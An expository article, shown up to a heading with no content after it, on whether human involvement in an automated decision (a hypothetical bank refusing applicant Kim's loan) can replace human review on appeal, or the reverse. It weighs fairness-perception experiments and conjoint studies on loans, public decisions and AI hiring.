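# Human Involvement in an Automated Decision and Human Review of It: Whether One Can Replace the Other

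## Where a human can enter an automated decision

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or helps to make, by applying a rule or statistical model to data about a person. Lenders, employers and courts all use such systems. A human can enter the process at two points. Someone can make, approve or check the decision before it takes effect (human involvement in the original decision), or re-examine it after the affected person has contested it (human review). Some systems have both, some have one and some have neither. Since automation exists largely to save staff time, an organisation that already pays for a human at one point has reason to ask whether it needs one at the other.

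In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues used a fictional bank customer called Kim in an experiment on how fair people find a loan procedure. Kim applies on the bank's website for a loan to buy a house, giving income, credit score, date of birth, employment status, education, number of dependents and the details of the loan. A few hours later, the bank refuses by e-mail. Kim is the decision subject, the person about whom the bank decides.

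### Four arrangements

The bank could have placed people in its procedure in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who acts before the refusal takes effect | Who acts if Kim contests it |
|---|---|---|
| No human | The model | Nobody, or the model again |
| Human in the original decision only | The model and an employee | Nobody, or the model again |
| Human at review only | The model | An employee |
| Human at both points | The model and an employee | The same employee or another one |

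If no human is involved at any stage, Kim gets a solely automated decision and sees only the e-mail, plus any reasons the bank attaches. In one version of the scenario, the e-mail listed the weight of each fact in the refusal and named three changes, any one of which would have secured the loan: borrowing 5% less, earning 10% more, or having a "Very Good" credit score. If the bank lets Kim contest the refusal, the system scores the application again. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, asked whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision. It normally will if neither the model nor the data has changed. Kim can correct a mistyped income and get a different answer, but a letter about six months of illness won't change the result if the model has no input for it.

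A bank could also send the contested case to a different algorithm. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) cites Marco Almada's proposal for automatic review by an algorithm supplied by a trusted third party. Kim would then get a second opinion, but still not from a person.

"No human" here means that no human worked on Kim's case. People still chose the data that trained the model and set the cut-off between approval and refusal. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, defines contestability broadly, as a system's openness to human intervention throughout its life, and warns against reducing human intervention to a person who makes the final decision. For Kim, a narrower sense matters more, namely the possibility of challenging this refusal and having the bank reconsider it.

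If an employee takes part only in the original decision, they see Kim's application and the model's output before the e-mail goes out and can change the result before it does any harm. But Kim doesn't yet know that a refusal is coming, so the employee doesn't know which facts Kim would dispute. Kim then receives the same e-mail as before, perhaps with an added line about human expertise, and no person looks at the case again.

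In the design known as human only on appeal, a person enters only at review, which has the opposite advantages. The employee opens the file because Kim has objected, and may have the objections to read. The employee can reverse the refusal, but by then it has stood for days or weeks and the house may have gone to another buyer. Applicants who accept their refusals never reach a person.

With a human at both points, an employee may already have reviewed Kim's refusal, and a person reviews it again when Kim objects. This arrangement costs the bank the most, and each substitution claim implies that the bank could remove the human from one of the two points.

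### What the human does in the original decision

"A human was involved" can describe quite different jobs. In one, an employee must sign every decision the model recommends, such as a refusal, before it goes out. The employee can veto the recommendation, but otherwise it stands. How effective this check is depends on how much time the employee has for each file and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

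In another arrangement, the employee sees only the cases in which the model has low confidence. Yurrita and colleagues used this arrangement for their imaginary bank, with the human as quality control against machine failures. Suppose the model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank's cutoff for approval is 80%. Estimates between 75% and 85% are too close to call, so the bank sends those files to an employee, who makes the final decision. The employee would decide Kim's application if the estimate were 79%, but at 40% the bank would refuse it automatically.

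Under this design, the bank can truthfully tell Kim that its process combines artificial intelligence with human expertise, even though no human took part in Kim's refusal. The model can also be confident and wrong. If Kim's income is recorded with a zero missing, the estimate may fall so far below the cut-off that the employee never sees the mistake.

The employee can also decide with the algorithm as adviser, reading the application and treating the model's estimate as one piece of information among others. Until the employee acts, the bank has no decision, whereas a bank whose employee signs off every case already has a refusal awaiting a signature. Kim could hardly tell from outside which arrangement the bank used.

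A decision is hybrid when a person actually contributes to it. If someone signs it only as a formality, it is still a solely automated decision because it lacks meaningful human involvement. The law has its own tests for what counts as meaningful.

### What the human does at review

Review varies at least as much. In a fresh review the employee decides Kim's case anew, while in a deferential review the employee starts from the refusal and looks for something wrong with it. If Kim's case is borderline, so that two sensible loan officers could disagree about it, a fresh review gives Kim a real chance of a different answer, but a deferential reviewer will find the refusal reasonable and let it stand.

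Lyons, Velloso and Miller offer Australian administrative law as a guide for designing ways to contest algorithmic decisions. It has separate institutions for different kinds of review. In a merits review, the reviewer looks at the facts, the law and the policy to see whether the decision was right, and can make a fresh decision. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful. The court cannot substitute its own decision, but it can order the original decision maker to decide again.

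Separate review means review by someone who took no part in the original decision, though that person may work for the same organisation. The BC Ombudsperson's *Quick Tips*, guidance for public organisations in British Columbia, recommends a right of appeal to "a higher decision maker within the organization". At Kim's bank, this would be a manager who has never seen the file but works for the same employer under the same lending targets.

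A reviewer who took no part in the first decision will not necessarily consider the case afresh. A manager may back a junior colleague out of habit, while the employee who first refused Kim may honestly try to start again. Whether the reviewer is the same person or a new one matters only if the bank has humans in both the original decision and the review. If the model alone refused Kim, any human reviewer will be new to the case.

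Finally, reviewers differ in what information they have. Yurrita and colleagues wrote two routes for contesting Kim's refusal. On one, Kim could raise objections and supply new information, and the same decision maker would reconsider. On the other, a human would make "a completely new decision", but with only the information that Kim had already given. A bank could combine the two by letting Kim give new information to a new decision maker.

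### Two substitution claims

The first substitution claim is that a human in the original decision makes human review unnecessary, because a person has already looked at Kim's case and a second look would repeat the work. A 2023 experiment by Yurrita and colleagues calls this claim into question. The second is that human review makes a human in the original decision unnecessary. If so, a bank can let the model decide everything, because anyone with a grievance can get a person to look at it.

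Whether involvement can replace review and whether review can replace involvement are questions that need different evidence. The first can be tested by comparing a bank that has a human only in the original decision with one that has humans at both points, to see whether the added review contributes anything. The second can be tested by comparing a bank that has humans at both points with one that has a human only at review. In this second comparison, applicants who never contest a refusal matter a great deal, because review does nothing for them, and so does any harm that builds up while a wrong refusal stands.

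One claim can therefore be true while the other is false. Suppose a procedure's quality is scored at 2 points with no human, 3 with a human only in the original decision, 6 with a human only at review, and 6 with humans at both points. With review in place, adding a human to the original decision gains nothing, so review fully replaces involvement. But adding review when a human is already involved in the original decision gains 3 points, so involvement does not replace review. These numbers are made up, but people who defend having a human only on appeal have roughly this pattern in mind.

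A weaker kind of substitution does run both ways. Let N, O, R and B be the scores with no human, a human in the original decision only, human review only, and both. Review adds less when a human has already taken part if B − O is smaller than R − N. This is equivalent to B − R being smaller than O − N, which means that a human in the original decision adds less when review is available. An experimenter who tests for an interaction between the two safeguards, meaning that the effect of one depends on the presence of the other, is testing for this partial overlap. Finding it would not settle whether either safeguard can be removed.

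Anyone who calls human review "unnecessary" also needs to say what it is unnecessary for. Kim may expect a human reviewer without being owed one. Kim may also be owed a reviewer, ethically or legally, even if that reviewer corrects very few mistakes. And a review could correct many mistakes while leaving applicants convinced that the bank had ignored them. These questions need separate evidence, because a survey of expectations can't be used to work out how many errors reviewers catch, or a count of those errors to work out what the bank owes Kim.

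### What makes a procedure seem fair

Research on expectations relies mostly on the idea of procedural fairness, which is the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its outcome. Kim might think the refusal was correct but the procedure was unfair, or the reverse. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker brought the idea into research through their studies of how people react to different ways of settling legal disputes.

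According to *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), Thibaut and Walker divided a dispute procedure into a process stage and a decision stage. The parties have process control if they can present their arguments and have enough time to do so. They have decision control to the extent that they influence the decision. Thibaut and Walker argued that people will let somebody else decide as long as they keep control of the process. *Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976), a paper from the same group, predicted that the favourite would be a procedure in which the disputants control the presentation of evidence and a third party controls the decision.

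Later writers usually call the first kind of control "voice". According to *Feeling heard*, a study of that experience in social relations, people have voice when they can express their views and the decision makers consider those views, even if the decision doesn't change. Later questionnaires therefore measure voice and influence over the outcome as separate items.

Kim's case shows that involving a human does not necessarily give the applicant more voice. Filling in a web form gives Kim very little voice. An employee who checks the form adds none unless Kim can speak or write to that employee, because the employee reads only what the model has already processed. Review gives Kim voice if Kim can object and explain, and much less if the reviewer works from the old file. Kim could also be given voice before the decision is made. Lyons, Velloso and Miller note that best practice in Australian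 administration is to warn people when a decision is likely to go against them and let them respond first. A bank could do the same, and Kim's explanation would then come early enough to prevent a refusal.

Gerald Leventhal thought control over the process was too narrow a basis for fairness, and in 1980 he set out six rules instead. Four of them matter most for Kim.

- **Consistency:** the bank applies the same procedure to everyone, and goes on doing so over time. A model that uses one set of weights does this almost by construction. Employees who use their judgement may not, so adding a human can cost the bank something here.
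- **Bias suppression:** nobody who decides has a stake in a particular result. An employee with a lending target has one, and so, arguably, does an employee who reviews their own refusal and would rather not have been wrong. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite Leventhal for the point that people see an appeal to the same decision maker as less fair than an appeal to a new one.
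- **Correctability:** the procedure includes some way to put right a flawed decision. Any working appeal meets this rule, whether a person or a machine hears it.
- **Ethicality:** the procedure conforms to personal or prevailing standards of ethics or morality.

The other two rules are that decision makers use accurate information and that they consider the opinions of affected groups, which is close to voice.

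In 2001 Jason Colquitt turned these ideas into a questionnaire. Colquitt explains in *Organizational Justice* (2012) that its items closely follow the writing of Thibaut and Walker and of Leventhal. Yurrita and colleagues used seven of them, on voice, influence over the outcome, consistency, lack of bias, accuracy, correctability and ethicality, and averaged the answers into a single score for procedural fairness. If a human checker makes a procedure look more ethical but less consistent, the two changes may cancel out in the average, and the checker will seem to have made no difference.

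All seven items measure perceptions. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues write that their field counts an act as just if most individuals perceive it to be so. A high score for Kim's bank would mean that people accept the procedure, but the bank might still be refusing the wrong applicants.

Six of the seven items name a feature that a reader can look for in a description of the bank's procedure, such as the same criteria for everyone or a way to appeal. The remaining item, ethicality, leaves the standard to the respondent, so one person may have privacy in mind and another compassion. It is also the only item that lets respondents directly express the belief that a bank should not turn a customer away unless a person has considered the customer's objections.

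## Experiments on whether a human in the original decision makes the process seem fair

Researchers usually test whether a procedure seems fair by describing it to people and asking them to rate it. Different groups read different versions, so a difference between their average ratings comes from either the changed wording or chance. Most experiments on human involvement change only who makes the original decision. In the 2023 loan experiment, Yurrita and colleagues also changed what Kim could do about the refusal, so their results are relevant to both substitution claims.

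### A refused loan in 24 versions

The researchers first ran a smaller study in which 58 people read about a refused home loan and said what they would contest. Twenty-eight said they would contest the facts behind the decision or the weight given to each, and ten objected to the use of artificial intelligence. The researchers used these answers to develop the two routes for contesting Kim's refusal, which let Kim dispute either the basis of the decision or the decision maker.

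For the main experiment, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of 267. Everyone read that the bank had refused Kim. Four details of the story varied:

- Kim wanted the money for a house or for a holiday.
- The e-mail explained the refusal or gave no reasons.
- The process was fully automated, or an employee made the final decision whenever the system had low confidence.
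- Kim had no way to contest the refusal, could send it back to the same decision maker with objections and new information, or could ask a human for a completely new decision based on the original information.

These options combine into 24 versions (2 × 2 × 2 × 3). Each participant read one, so each version had about 11 readers. The main comparisons used larger groups because the researchers pooled the versions. To measure the effect of oversight, they compared the roughly 133 people whose story included the employee with the roughly 133 whose story did not, regardless of the story's other details.

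Participants then rated the procedure on the seven fairness items, using a scale from −3 to 3. Before collecting data, the researchers had publicly registered their predictions. They expected oversight by an employee to raise the averaged score for procedural fairness. They also expected the value of contesting to depend on whether a human had overseen the original decision.

### What raised the ratings

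Neither prediction held. The average scores with and without the employee were almost identical (p = 0.95, meaning that if oversight had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large 95% of the time). A high p-value can't show that an effect is absent, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 7.43, meaning the ratings were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it made one. This is usually considered moderate evidence for no effect.

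The chance to contest had a strong effect, accounting for 14% of the variation in scores that remained after setting aside the other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.14). It helped about as much at the bank with the employee as at the fully automated one, with a Bayes factor of 13.35 in favour of no interaction between contesting and oversight.

This is the experiment's strongest evidence against the first substitution claim, that involvement makes review unnecessary. Having an employee decide the doubtful cases did not reduce the value people placed on Kim's chance to contest. But the evidence concerns contesting in general, and the bank did not need a human reviewer to get the benefit. Both routes scored well above the bank with no review, and their averaged scores did not differ detectably (p = 0.45).

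Part of the effect is also close to true by definition. Any appeal satisfies the item on correctability, so participants who read about an appeal were largely reporting that they had read about one. Contesting accounted for 46% of the variation in answers to that item. The gains elsewhere were smaller. The average for voice rose from −1.84 with no review to −0.81 when Kim could send the case back and −0.65 when a human would decide it anew. The averages for influence over the outcome were −1.69, −1.21 and −1.30, respectively. All six averages are negative, so even with a right to contest, participants on the whole did not think that Kim had a say.

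The voice figures are odd in another way, because letting Kim object and supply new information did no better than a fresh decision on the old file. Perhaps participants doubted that the same decision maker would listen.

Human oversight of the original decision did not raise the rating for any of the seven items, and it slightly lowered the ratings for consistency and lack of bias, so the average does not seem to reflect opposite effects that cancel out. Oversight interacted with contesting on voice and on influence over the outcome (p < 0.05 for each), so the benefit of contesting may depend on oversight for these two items. The effects were small, and the researchers had not predicted them.

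### The ethicality result

The case for a human reviewer in particular comes from one of the seven items, ethicality. On the other six, the two routes for contesting did not differ detectably. For ethicality, Yurrita and colleagues report a contrast of −0.81 between the routes (p < 0.05), which most naturally means a gap of 0.81 points on the seven-point scale. They conclude that people's ethical standards may require a human in the review.

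They then checked whether this gap depended on oversight and found no interaction. If the employee in the original decision had already met the ethical demand for a human, a human reviewer should have mattered less at that bank than at the fully automated one. Since it did not, the researchers write that the data "could suggest" that a human in the original decision "is no substitute for human intervention in the review process" where ethical standards are concerned. They label the whole analysis exploratory.

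The caution is justified, first because the ethicality gap could be due to chance. The researchers compared the two routes on seven items without predicting a difference on any of them. If the routes were equivalent and the items independent, at least one of the seven comparisons would still fall below p = 0.05 about 30% of the time. The items overlap in meaning, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The researchers guarded against this problem in their eleven registered predictions by setting a much stricter threshold of p < 0.0045, but they report the ethicality gap only as below 0.05.

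The finding of no interaction between route and oversight is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because testing for one meant splitting participants by both factors, which left about 45 people in each group. If individual answers on ethicality have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as the published figures for the voice item roughly imply, the estimate of how much oversight changes the effect of human review has a margin of error of about ±0.9 points, which is larger than the 0.81-point gap.

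The experiment was more likely to detect full substitution than partial substitution. If human review added 1.6 points of ethicality at the automated bank and nothing at the bank with the employee, involvement would replace review entirely. On the same assumptions, an experiment of this size would detect that difference about nine times in ten. If review instead added 1.08 points at the first bank and 0.54 at the second, involvement would replace half of review's effect, and the experiment would detect the difference only about one time in five. The data therefore count against full replacement, provided the gap is real, but they offer little evidence about partial replacement.

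### A human reviewer or a new one

Even if the ethicality gap is real, human involvement may not explain it. The two routes differed in who reviewed the case, whether Kim could add information and whether the reviewer started afresh. The new information should have made the first route look better, so it is unlikely to explain why participants preferred the second. The fresh decision could explain it. Someone might think it wrong for a bank to rescore an application and call that a review, but accept any process that starts afresh.

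At the bank with the employee, both routes could involve a person. The researchers said that if a human had overseen the original decision, the same human would oversee the reconsideration under the first route. The second route sent the case to a different human, so the clear difference was whether the person was new to the case. A participant who cared only about separate review would have preferred the second route at both banks, which would produce the pattern in the data, a gap between the routes with no interaction.

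On this reading, the employee in the original decision can't replace the reviewer because no decision maker can give a second opinion on their own decision. A different algorithm might then have satisfied participants as well as a different human did. The experiment can't rule this out, because no version offered Kim a second algorithm or a fresh decision by the same employee.

The separateness reading also has a weakness. The employee stepped in only when the system had low confidence, so participants may have pictured the system reconsidering the case without anyone looking at it. The sample wording in the paper's appendix, written for the fully automated bank, mentions only "the same artificial intelligence system". Participants who pictured this were still comparing a machine with a human.

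The experiment also may not have included a human in the original decision. Participants were not told whether the employee had seen Kim's application. Those who saw the explained refusal could have guessed so, since borrowing 5% less would have secured the loan, but the others had no basis for guessing. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a bank with a policy of checking doubtful cases, but not how they would respond if an employee had studied Kim's application and turned it down, which is when a bank could most plausibly argue that further human review is redundant.

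A cleaner test would tell participants in every version that an employee had read the file, that Kim could add the same information, and that the review would produce a fresh decision. Only the reviewer would vary: the same employee, another employee, or a second algorithm. If participants rated the two new reviewers alike, they would be asking for a reviewer separate from the original decision. If they rated the second employee above the second algorithm, they would be asking for a human.

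### What the loan experiment implies for removing the first human

The second substitution claim is that human review makes a human in the original decision unnecessary. People who defend using a human only on appeal can cite the averaged fairness score, which was about the same for the bank with humans at both stages as for the bank with a human only at review.

But the employee did not raise the ratings at the bank without review either. Review can replace involvement only if involvement contributes something, and here it contributed nothing that participants noticed. The result is therefore better evidence that this kind of oversight failed than that review succeeded. An employee who read every file might raise the ratings, and the experiment does not show whether review would then make up for that employee's absence.

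The story also leaves out the applicants for whom a human in the original decision matters most. In every version with a review, Kim "has decided to appeal". Nobody rated the procedure from the position of an applicant who gives up after the first e-mail or loses the house during the review. For the bank, the data support only the fairly narrow conclusion that customers asked to judge a refusal from the outside do not seem to miss a check on low-confidence cases.

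### What participants wrote

After the ratings, participants could say in their own words what would have made the process fairer. Seventy-five of the 267 (28%) asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version included the employee. Thirteen wanted a human to make the final decision in every case. One wrote that a human should review each application, "not just the ones which have low confidence".

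These answers suggest why oversight may not have changed the ratings. Yurrita and colleagues propose that people sort decision makers into human and not human. Since the system at Kim's bank made the first assessment and most of the final decisions, participants may have classed the whole process, including the employee's part, as not human.

In their answers, forty-seven participants wanted Kim to be able to discuss or negotiate the result with a person. Seventeen wrote that the bank should sometimes consider individual circumstances, and one mentioned people who lost their jobs in the pandemic and fell behind on their bills. Several thought a person would be more lenient in a close case, and one believed that a human who saw how narrowly Kim had missed "would have just let it slide". An employee who silently confirms or changes the system's decision does not offer the conversation some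 participants wanted. A reviewer might offer one, although neither route in the experiment promised Kim this.

Other participants saw advantages in leaving humans out. Forty-seven praised the speed of the process, 44 liked that it treated everyone the same way, and 39 thought an algorithm would remove human prejudice. One wrote that the process could not be biased "because it's AI". These views fit the finding that participants saw the process as slightly less consistent and slightly more biased when the story included the employee.

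The questions were optional and open-ended, so the counts show what participants thought to mention rather than how many would have agreed if asked. The story also prompted some of the answers. Kim's case was clearly borderline, which makes a request for human judgement more natural than it would be for an applicant with no prospect of repaying, and the introduction gave speed as the bank's reason for automating.

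### Experiments in which a human did help

Other researchers have found that a human in the original decision makes it seem fairer, sometimes by a wide margin. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) ran the largest of the experiments with a hybrid decision, reported in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to rate three kinds of public decision: police predicting where violent crime would occur, a school choosing among applicants, and an immigration office deciding where to settle refugees.

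Each participant read about one division of labour between human and algorithm, applied to all three decisions. One group read that the human decided alone. A second read that the human saw the algorithm's estimate but always analysed the case separately before deciding. A third read that the decision usually followed the algorithm and that the human only sometimes analysed the case. The last group read that the algorithm decided alone. The table gives the average fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

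| Who decides | Policing | School admission | Refugee settlement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, and a human analysis every time | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, and a human analysis sometimes | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Full human analysis raised the overall rating by 0.56 points over the algorithm alone. Occasional human analysis raised it by only 0.20 points, an increase that was statistically significant across the three decisions together (p = 0.031) but not for policing or refugee settlement separately. Every average was above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants on the whole found even the fully automated procedures acceptable.

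Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how accurate they thought each procedure would be. Participants expected the algorithm with a full human analysis to be the most accurate, which explained much of why they rated it fairer than the human alone. Expected accuracy did not explain why they rated the algorithm alone so low, since they thought it was about as accurate as the human.

One possible reason is that participants in the fully automated group read that the algorithm's decision was final and that no human could override it, while in the other three groups a human always made the final decision. The comparison therefore removed the human from the original decision and also ruled out a human remedy. Some of the 0.56 points may reflect the missing remedy. A version in which the algorithm decided and a person could later reverse its decision would have shown how much.

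Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) report a still larger effect in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Their experiment concerned a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals, a case based on a system planned in Amsterdam. In the hybrid version, the system flagged suspicious properties, and a civil servant assessed its output and decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the automated version, the system's output alone triggered the warning. The 223 participants rated the decision maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the person affected) and integrity, and then the fairness of the process.

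Participants rated the hybrid version higher on all three qualities and about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The gain in fairness was associated with higher ratings for ability and integrity. Benevolence rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3 but stayed negative, so participants did not think the city meant well by the owner even with a civil servant in charge. Participants weren't told in any version whether the owner could contest the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the civil servant would still make the process seem fairer to people who expected a review.

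### Why the results on hybrid decisions conflict

The human often had a different role in studies that found no benefit from human involvement than in those that found a large one. In the 2025 paper, Yurrita and colleagues distinguish supervisory control, in which the machine decides and a human oversees it, from advisory control, in which the machine advises and the human decides. They think their earlier experiment found no benefit because Kim's bank used supervisory control, and that the civil servant raised the ratings because participants could see that a person was in charge.

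They cite Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), who compared a fully automated process with one in which a human supervised every algorithmic decision and found no significant difference in perceived fairness. If the employee at Kim's bank failed to make the process seem fairer only because the employee saw so few cases, a supervisor who saw every case should have done better.

| Experiment | The human's part in the original decision | Gain in rated fairness over full automation |
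|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Supervises every decision | None found |
| Yurrita and colleagues, 2023 | Decides only the low-confidence cases | None found |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Sometimes analyses the case | 0.20 points |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Always analyses the case | 0.56 points |
| Yurrita and colleagues, 2025 | Assesses the system's output and decides | 1.25 points |

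The gains in the table grow as the human does more of the deciding, but they come from experiments that differ in country, decision and questionnaire. Only the increase from 0.20 to 0.56 isolates the effect of the human's role, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach changed that role and kept everything else the same.

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. Individual ratings in their experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.55 points, so a gain of 0.20 is about an eighth of a standard deviation. Detecting a gain that small reliably, with one rating per person, would take more than 900 people per group. The loan experiment had about 133 per group, enough to rule out an effect larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation but too few to detect a small benefit from occasional checks. Its failure to find an effect is therefore compatible with a gain of 0.20 points, but hard to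 reconcile with gains as large as 0.56 or 1.25, which were both found in cases where the human had a larger role.

The experiments also asked different questions. Most of the seven items in the loan experiment ask about features of the procedure, and an employee who checks a few files has no obvious effect on several of these. In 2025, Yurrita and colleagues asked 17 questions about the decision maker and then one about fairness. Participants had by then spent several minutes thinking about who was deciding, which may have led them to give the civil servant more weight in their answer.

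Perceived fairness also depends on what people compare the hybrid process with. Nagtegaal (2021) asked public employees about managerial decisions, and accounts of the results differ in emphasis. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, employees rated humans as fairer than algorithms for complex tasks and algorithms as fairer for simple ones. The combination fell in between and was not statistically different from the human alone. Yurrita and colleagues add that for complex tasks, employees preferred the combination only when they saw it side by side with a purely human procedure, not when separate groups each rated one procedure. Kim's case used separate groups, so participants who read about the employee had no fully automated bank to compare with, which the researchers list as a limitation.

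Automated decisions may also seem less fair partly because they lack an explanation, which people perhaps take for granted when a human decides. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate decisions on refugee transfers, daycare places and university admission. Some read that a human had decided and others that a machine had, with reasons ranging from none to an account of how the rule applied to the particular case. Human decisions seemed fairer overall, but case-specific reasons improved the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones and closed most of the gap.

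The employee's small role is still the better explanation for the result of the loan experiment. Half of the refusals there came with reasons and two-thirds with a chance to contest, so perhaps here too an employee could add little to how fair the process seemed. But then the employee should have raised the ratings at the bank that offered Kim no review, and the ratings showed no sign of this.

### Oversight and appeals in the same experiment

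Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested human oversight and appeals against the same baseline. Participants read dozens of very short stories about companies that used algorithms to choose advertisements, suggest songs, remove videos, hire staff or settle insurance claims. After each story, they used a slider from −100 to 100 to rate how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. Legitimacy differs slightly from fairness, since a person can accept a company's right to make a decision and still think it treated somebody unfairly.

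In four of the nine surveys, some stories included only a notice that a computer had made the decision. Others said that the company had hired a professional to oversee the automated decision, or that people could appeal to a review board. Compared with the notice alone, the option to appeal raised the ratings in two surveys, by 4.54 and 8.33 points. It made no detectable difference in the other two, in which some decisions rested partly on a person's race or on the day of the week. The human overseer did not raise the ratings in any of the four surveys and lowered them by 6.49 points in one.

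This agrees with the loan experiment on the main point, that a chance to contest a decision improves people's view of a procedure more than a human overseer does. However, the gains are small, at about 2% and 4% of the slider's length. They also seem to come mostly from decisions that went against the person. When Martin and Waldman compared surveys with and without safeguards, the average for bad outcomes was −4.07 without an appeal and 17.89 with one, while the average for good outcomes rose only from 33.23 to 35.83. Kim's story always ended in a refusal, so it showed appeals in the situation where they help most.

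The surveys do not settle either substitution claim, because no story combined an overseer with an appeal. In their discussion, Martin and Waldman describe the appeal as one to a human decision maker, but participants read only the words "review board". Most participants probably pictured a group of people who had not made the first decision, so the surveys again do not separate the effect of having a human reviewer from the effect of having a new one.

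Appeals do not always improve fairness ratings. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) studied how people experience contesting Facebook's content moderation and tested several designs for an appeal. Yurrita and colleagues report that none of the designs made the process seem fairer. The setting may explain the difference, since a bank's customers can switch banks more easily than users can leave a network their friends are on. The form of the questions may matter too. If a questionnaire includes an item on correctability, almost any appeal will raise the score, whereas people asked a general question about fairness may give no weight to an appeal they expect to lose.

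## Who people want as reviewer, at what stage, and why

In most of the fairness experiments, each participant rated only one procedure. They could approve of both an employee's involvement at Kim's bank and an appeal without saying which they would rather keep. Choices between procedures show more about people's priorities, because picking one means giving up what the other offers.

### How choices reveal the weight of each feature

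In a choice-based conjoint experiment, people see two options side by side, described by the same list of features, and pick one. They repeat this with new combinations. A computer sets each feature at random, independently of the others, which lets researchers work out how much each one affects people's choices.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used the method with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one they would prefer to evaluate them. The systems differed in who decided, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

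In one pair of systems, System A let the AI decide alone, wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. System B had a human decide after hearing the AI's suggestion and gave applicants an explanation, but wrongly rejected 30%. The two were otherwise the same. Someone who picks B may have wanted the human or the explanation, and a single choice can't show which. But over thousands of choices, the human appears with and without an explanation, and with low and high error rates, so the effects of the other features average out.

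The 1,919 people saw 30,704 system descriptions, about half of which offered human re-review. They chose 57.9% of the systems with re-review and 42.3% of those without it. Because re-review was assigned at random, the gap of 15.6 percentage points measures how much it added to a system's appeal. The table gives the same measure for every feature.

| Change to the hiring system | Gain in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
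|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

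If these weights simply add up, System B gains 28.7 points for the human and 12.8 for the explanation, and loses 28.5 for its errors. That puts it 13 points above an even split, so about 63% of job seekers would choose it.

The job seekers therefore cared more about a human in the original decision than about a human on appeal. In the loan experiment, by contrast, the chance to contest raised the fairness ratings and a supervising employee did not. Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that ran the 2020 experiment on supervised decisions) suggest that the human mattered more here because their descriptions named a human who decides, while the bank's employee only supervised. They also point out that their participants had to choose between two systems, which makes it easy to notice when only one has a human.

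### The value of a second human to job seekers

The experiment varied both human involvement and human re-review, so it covers all four arrangements Kim's bank could have used. The published averages imply roughly the following shares, where 50% means a system won as often as it lost.

| Who decides | Chosen without re-review | Chosen with human re-review |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 25% | 39% |
| A human, with AI | 51% | 67% |

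Job seekers valued re-review slightly more when a human had already been involved in the original decision, so that involvement did not make human review unnecessary to them. Re-review added about 16 points with a human involved (second row), compared with 14 in the first row. The difference between the two gains was 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.7).

The "slightly more" result depends on the scale. Percentage-point gains tend to be larger for options that start near 50% than for unpopular ones. On the odds scale, re-review roughly doubles a system's odds in both rows, and the difference between the rows is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). The safer conclusion is that re-review was about equally valuable whether or not a human made the decision. Even on the odds scale, the figures are consistent with only a small loss of value, perhaps a tenth at most.

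This is stronger evidence against the first substitution claim than the loan experiment, because every participant who saw re-review knew that a human would do it, and the sample was about seven times as large.

The second substitution claim is also unsupported. Job seekers still wanted a human involved in the initial decision when they could count on a human to review a rejection. Human involvement in the decision added about 28 points when re-review was available and 26 when it was not.

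The comparison is weakened because, in half of the systems with a human, the AI screened applicants first and the human decided only among those who passed. For an applicant rejected at screening, re-review would have been the first human look at the application. But full substitution would still have been visible in the comparison. If re-review had been worth nothing when the human saw every application, and the usual 14 points when the AI screened first, its average value would have been 7 points, far below the 16 that job seekers' choices imply.

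A more serious limitation is that the safeguards had no stated drawbacks. Job seekers weren't told, for example, that re-review would take three weeks or that a system with two humans would be slower to fill the job, and people seldom turn down a benefit with no apparent drawback. The experiment shows that job seekers did not consider the second human redundant, but not that they would accept a delay to get one. They also weren't told whether the re-reviewer would be a new person or would decide afresh. And since re-review was always human, the experiment can't show how job seekers would have felt about an algorithm in that role.

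### A human before the decision or a human on appeal

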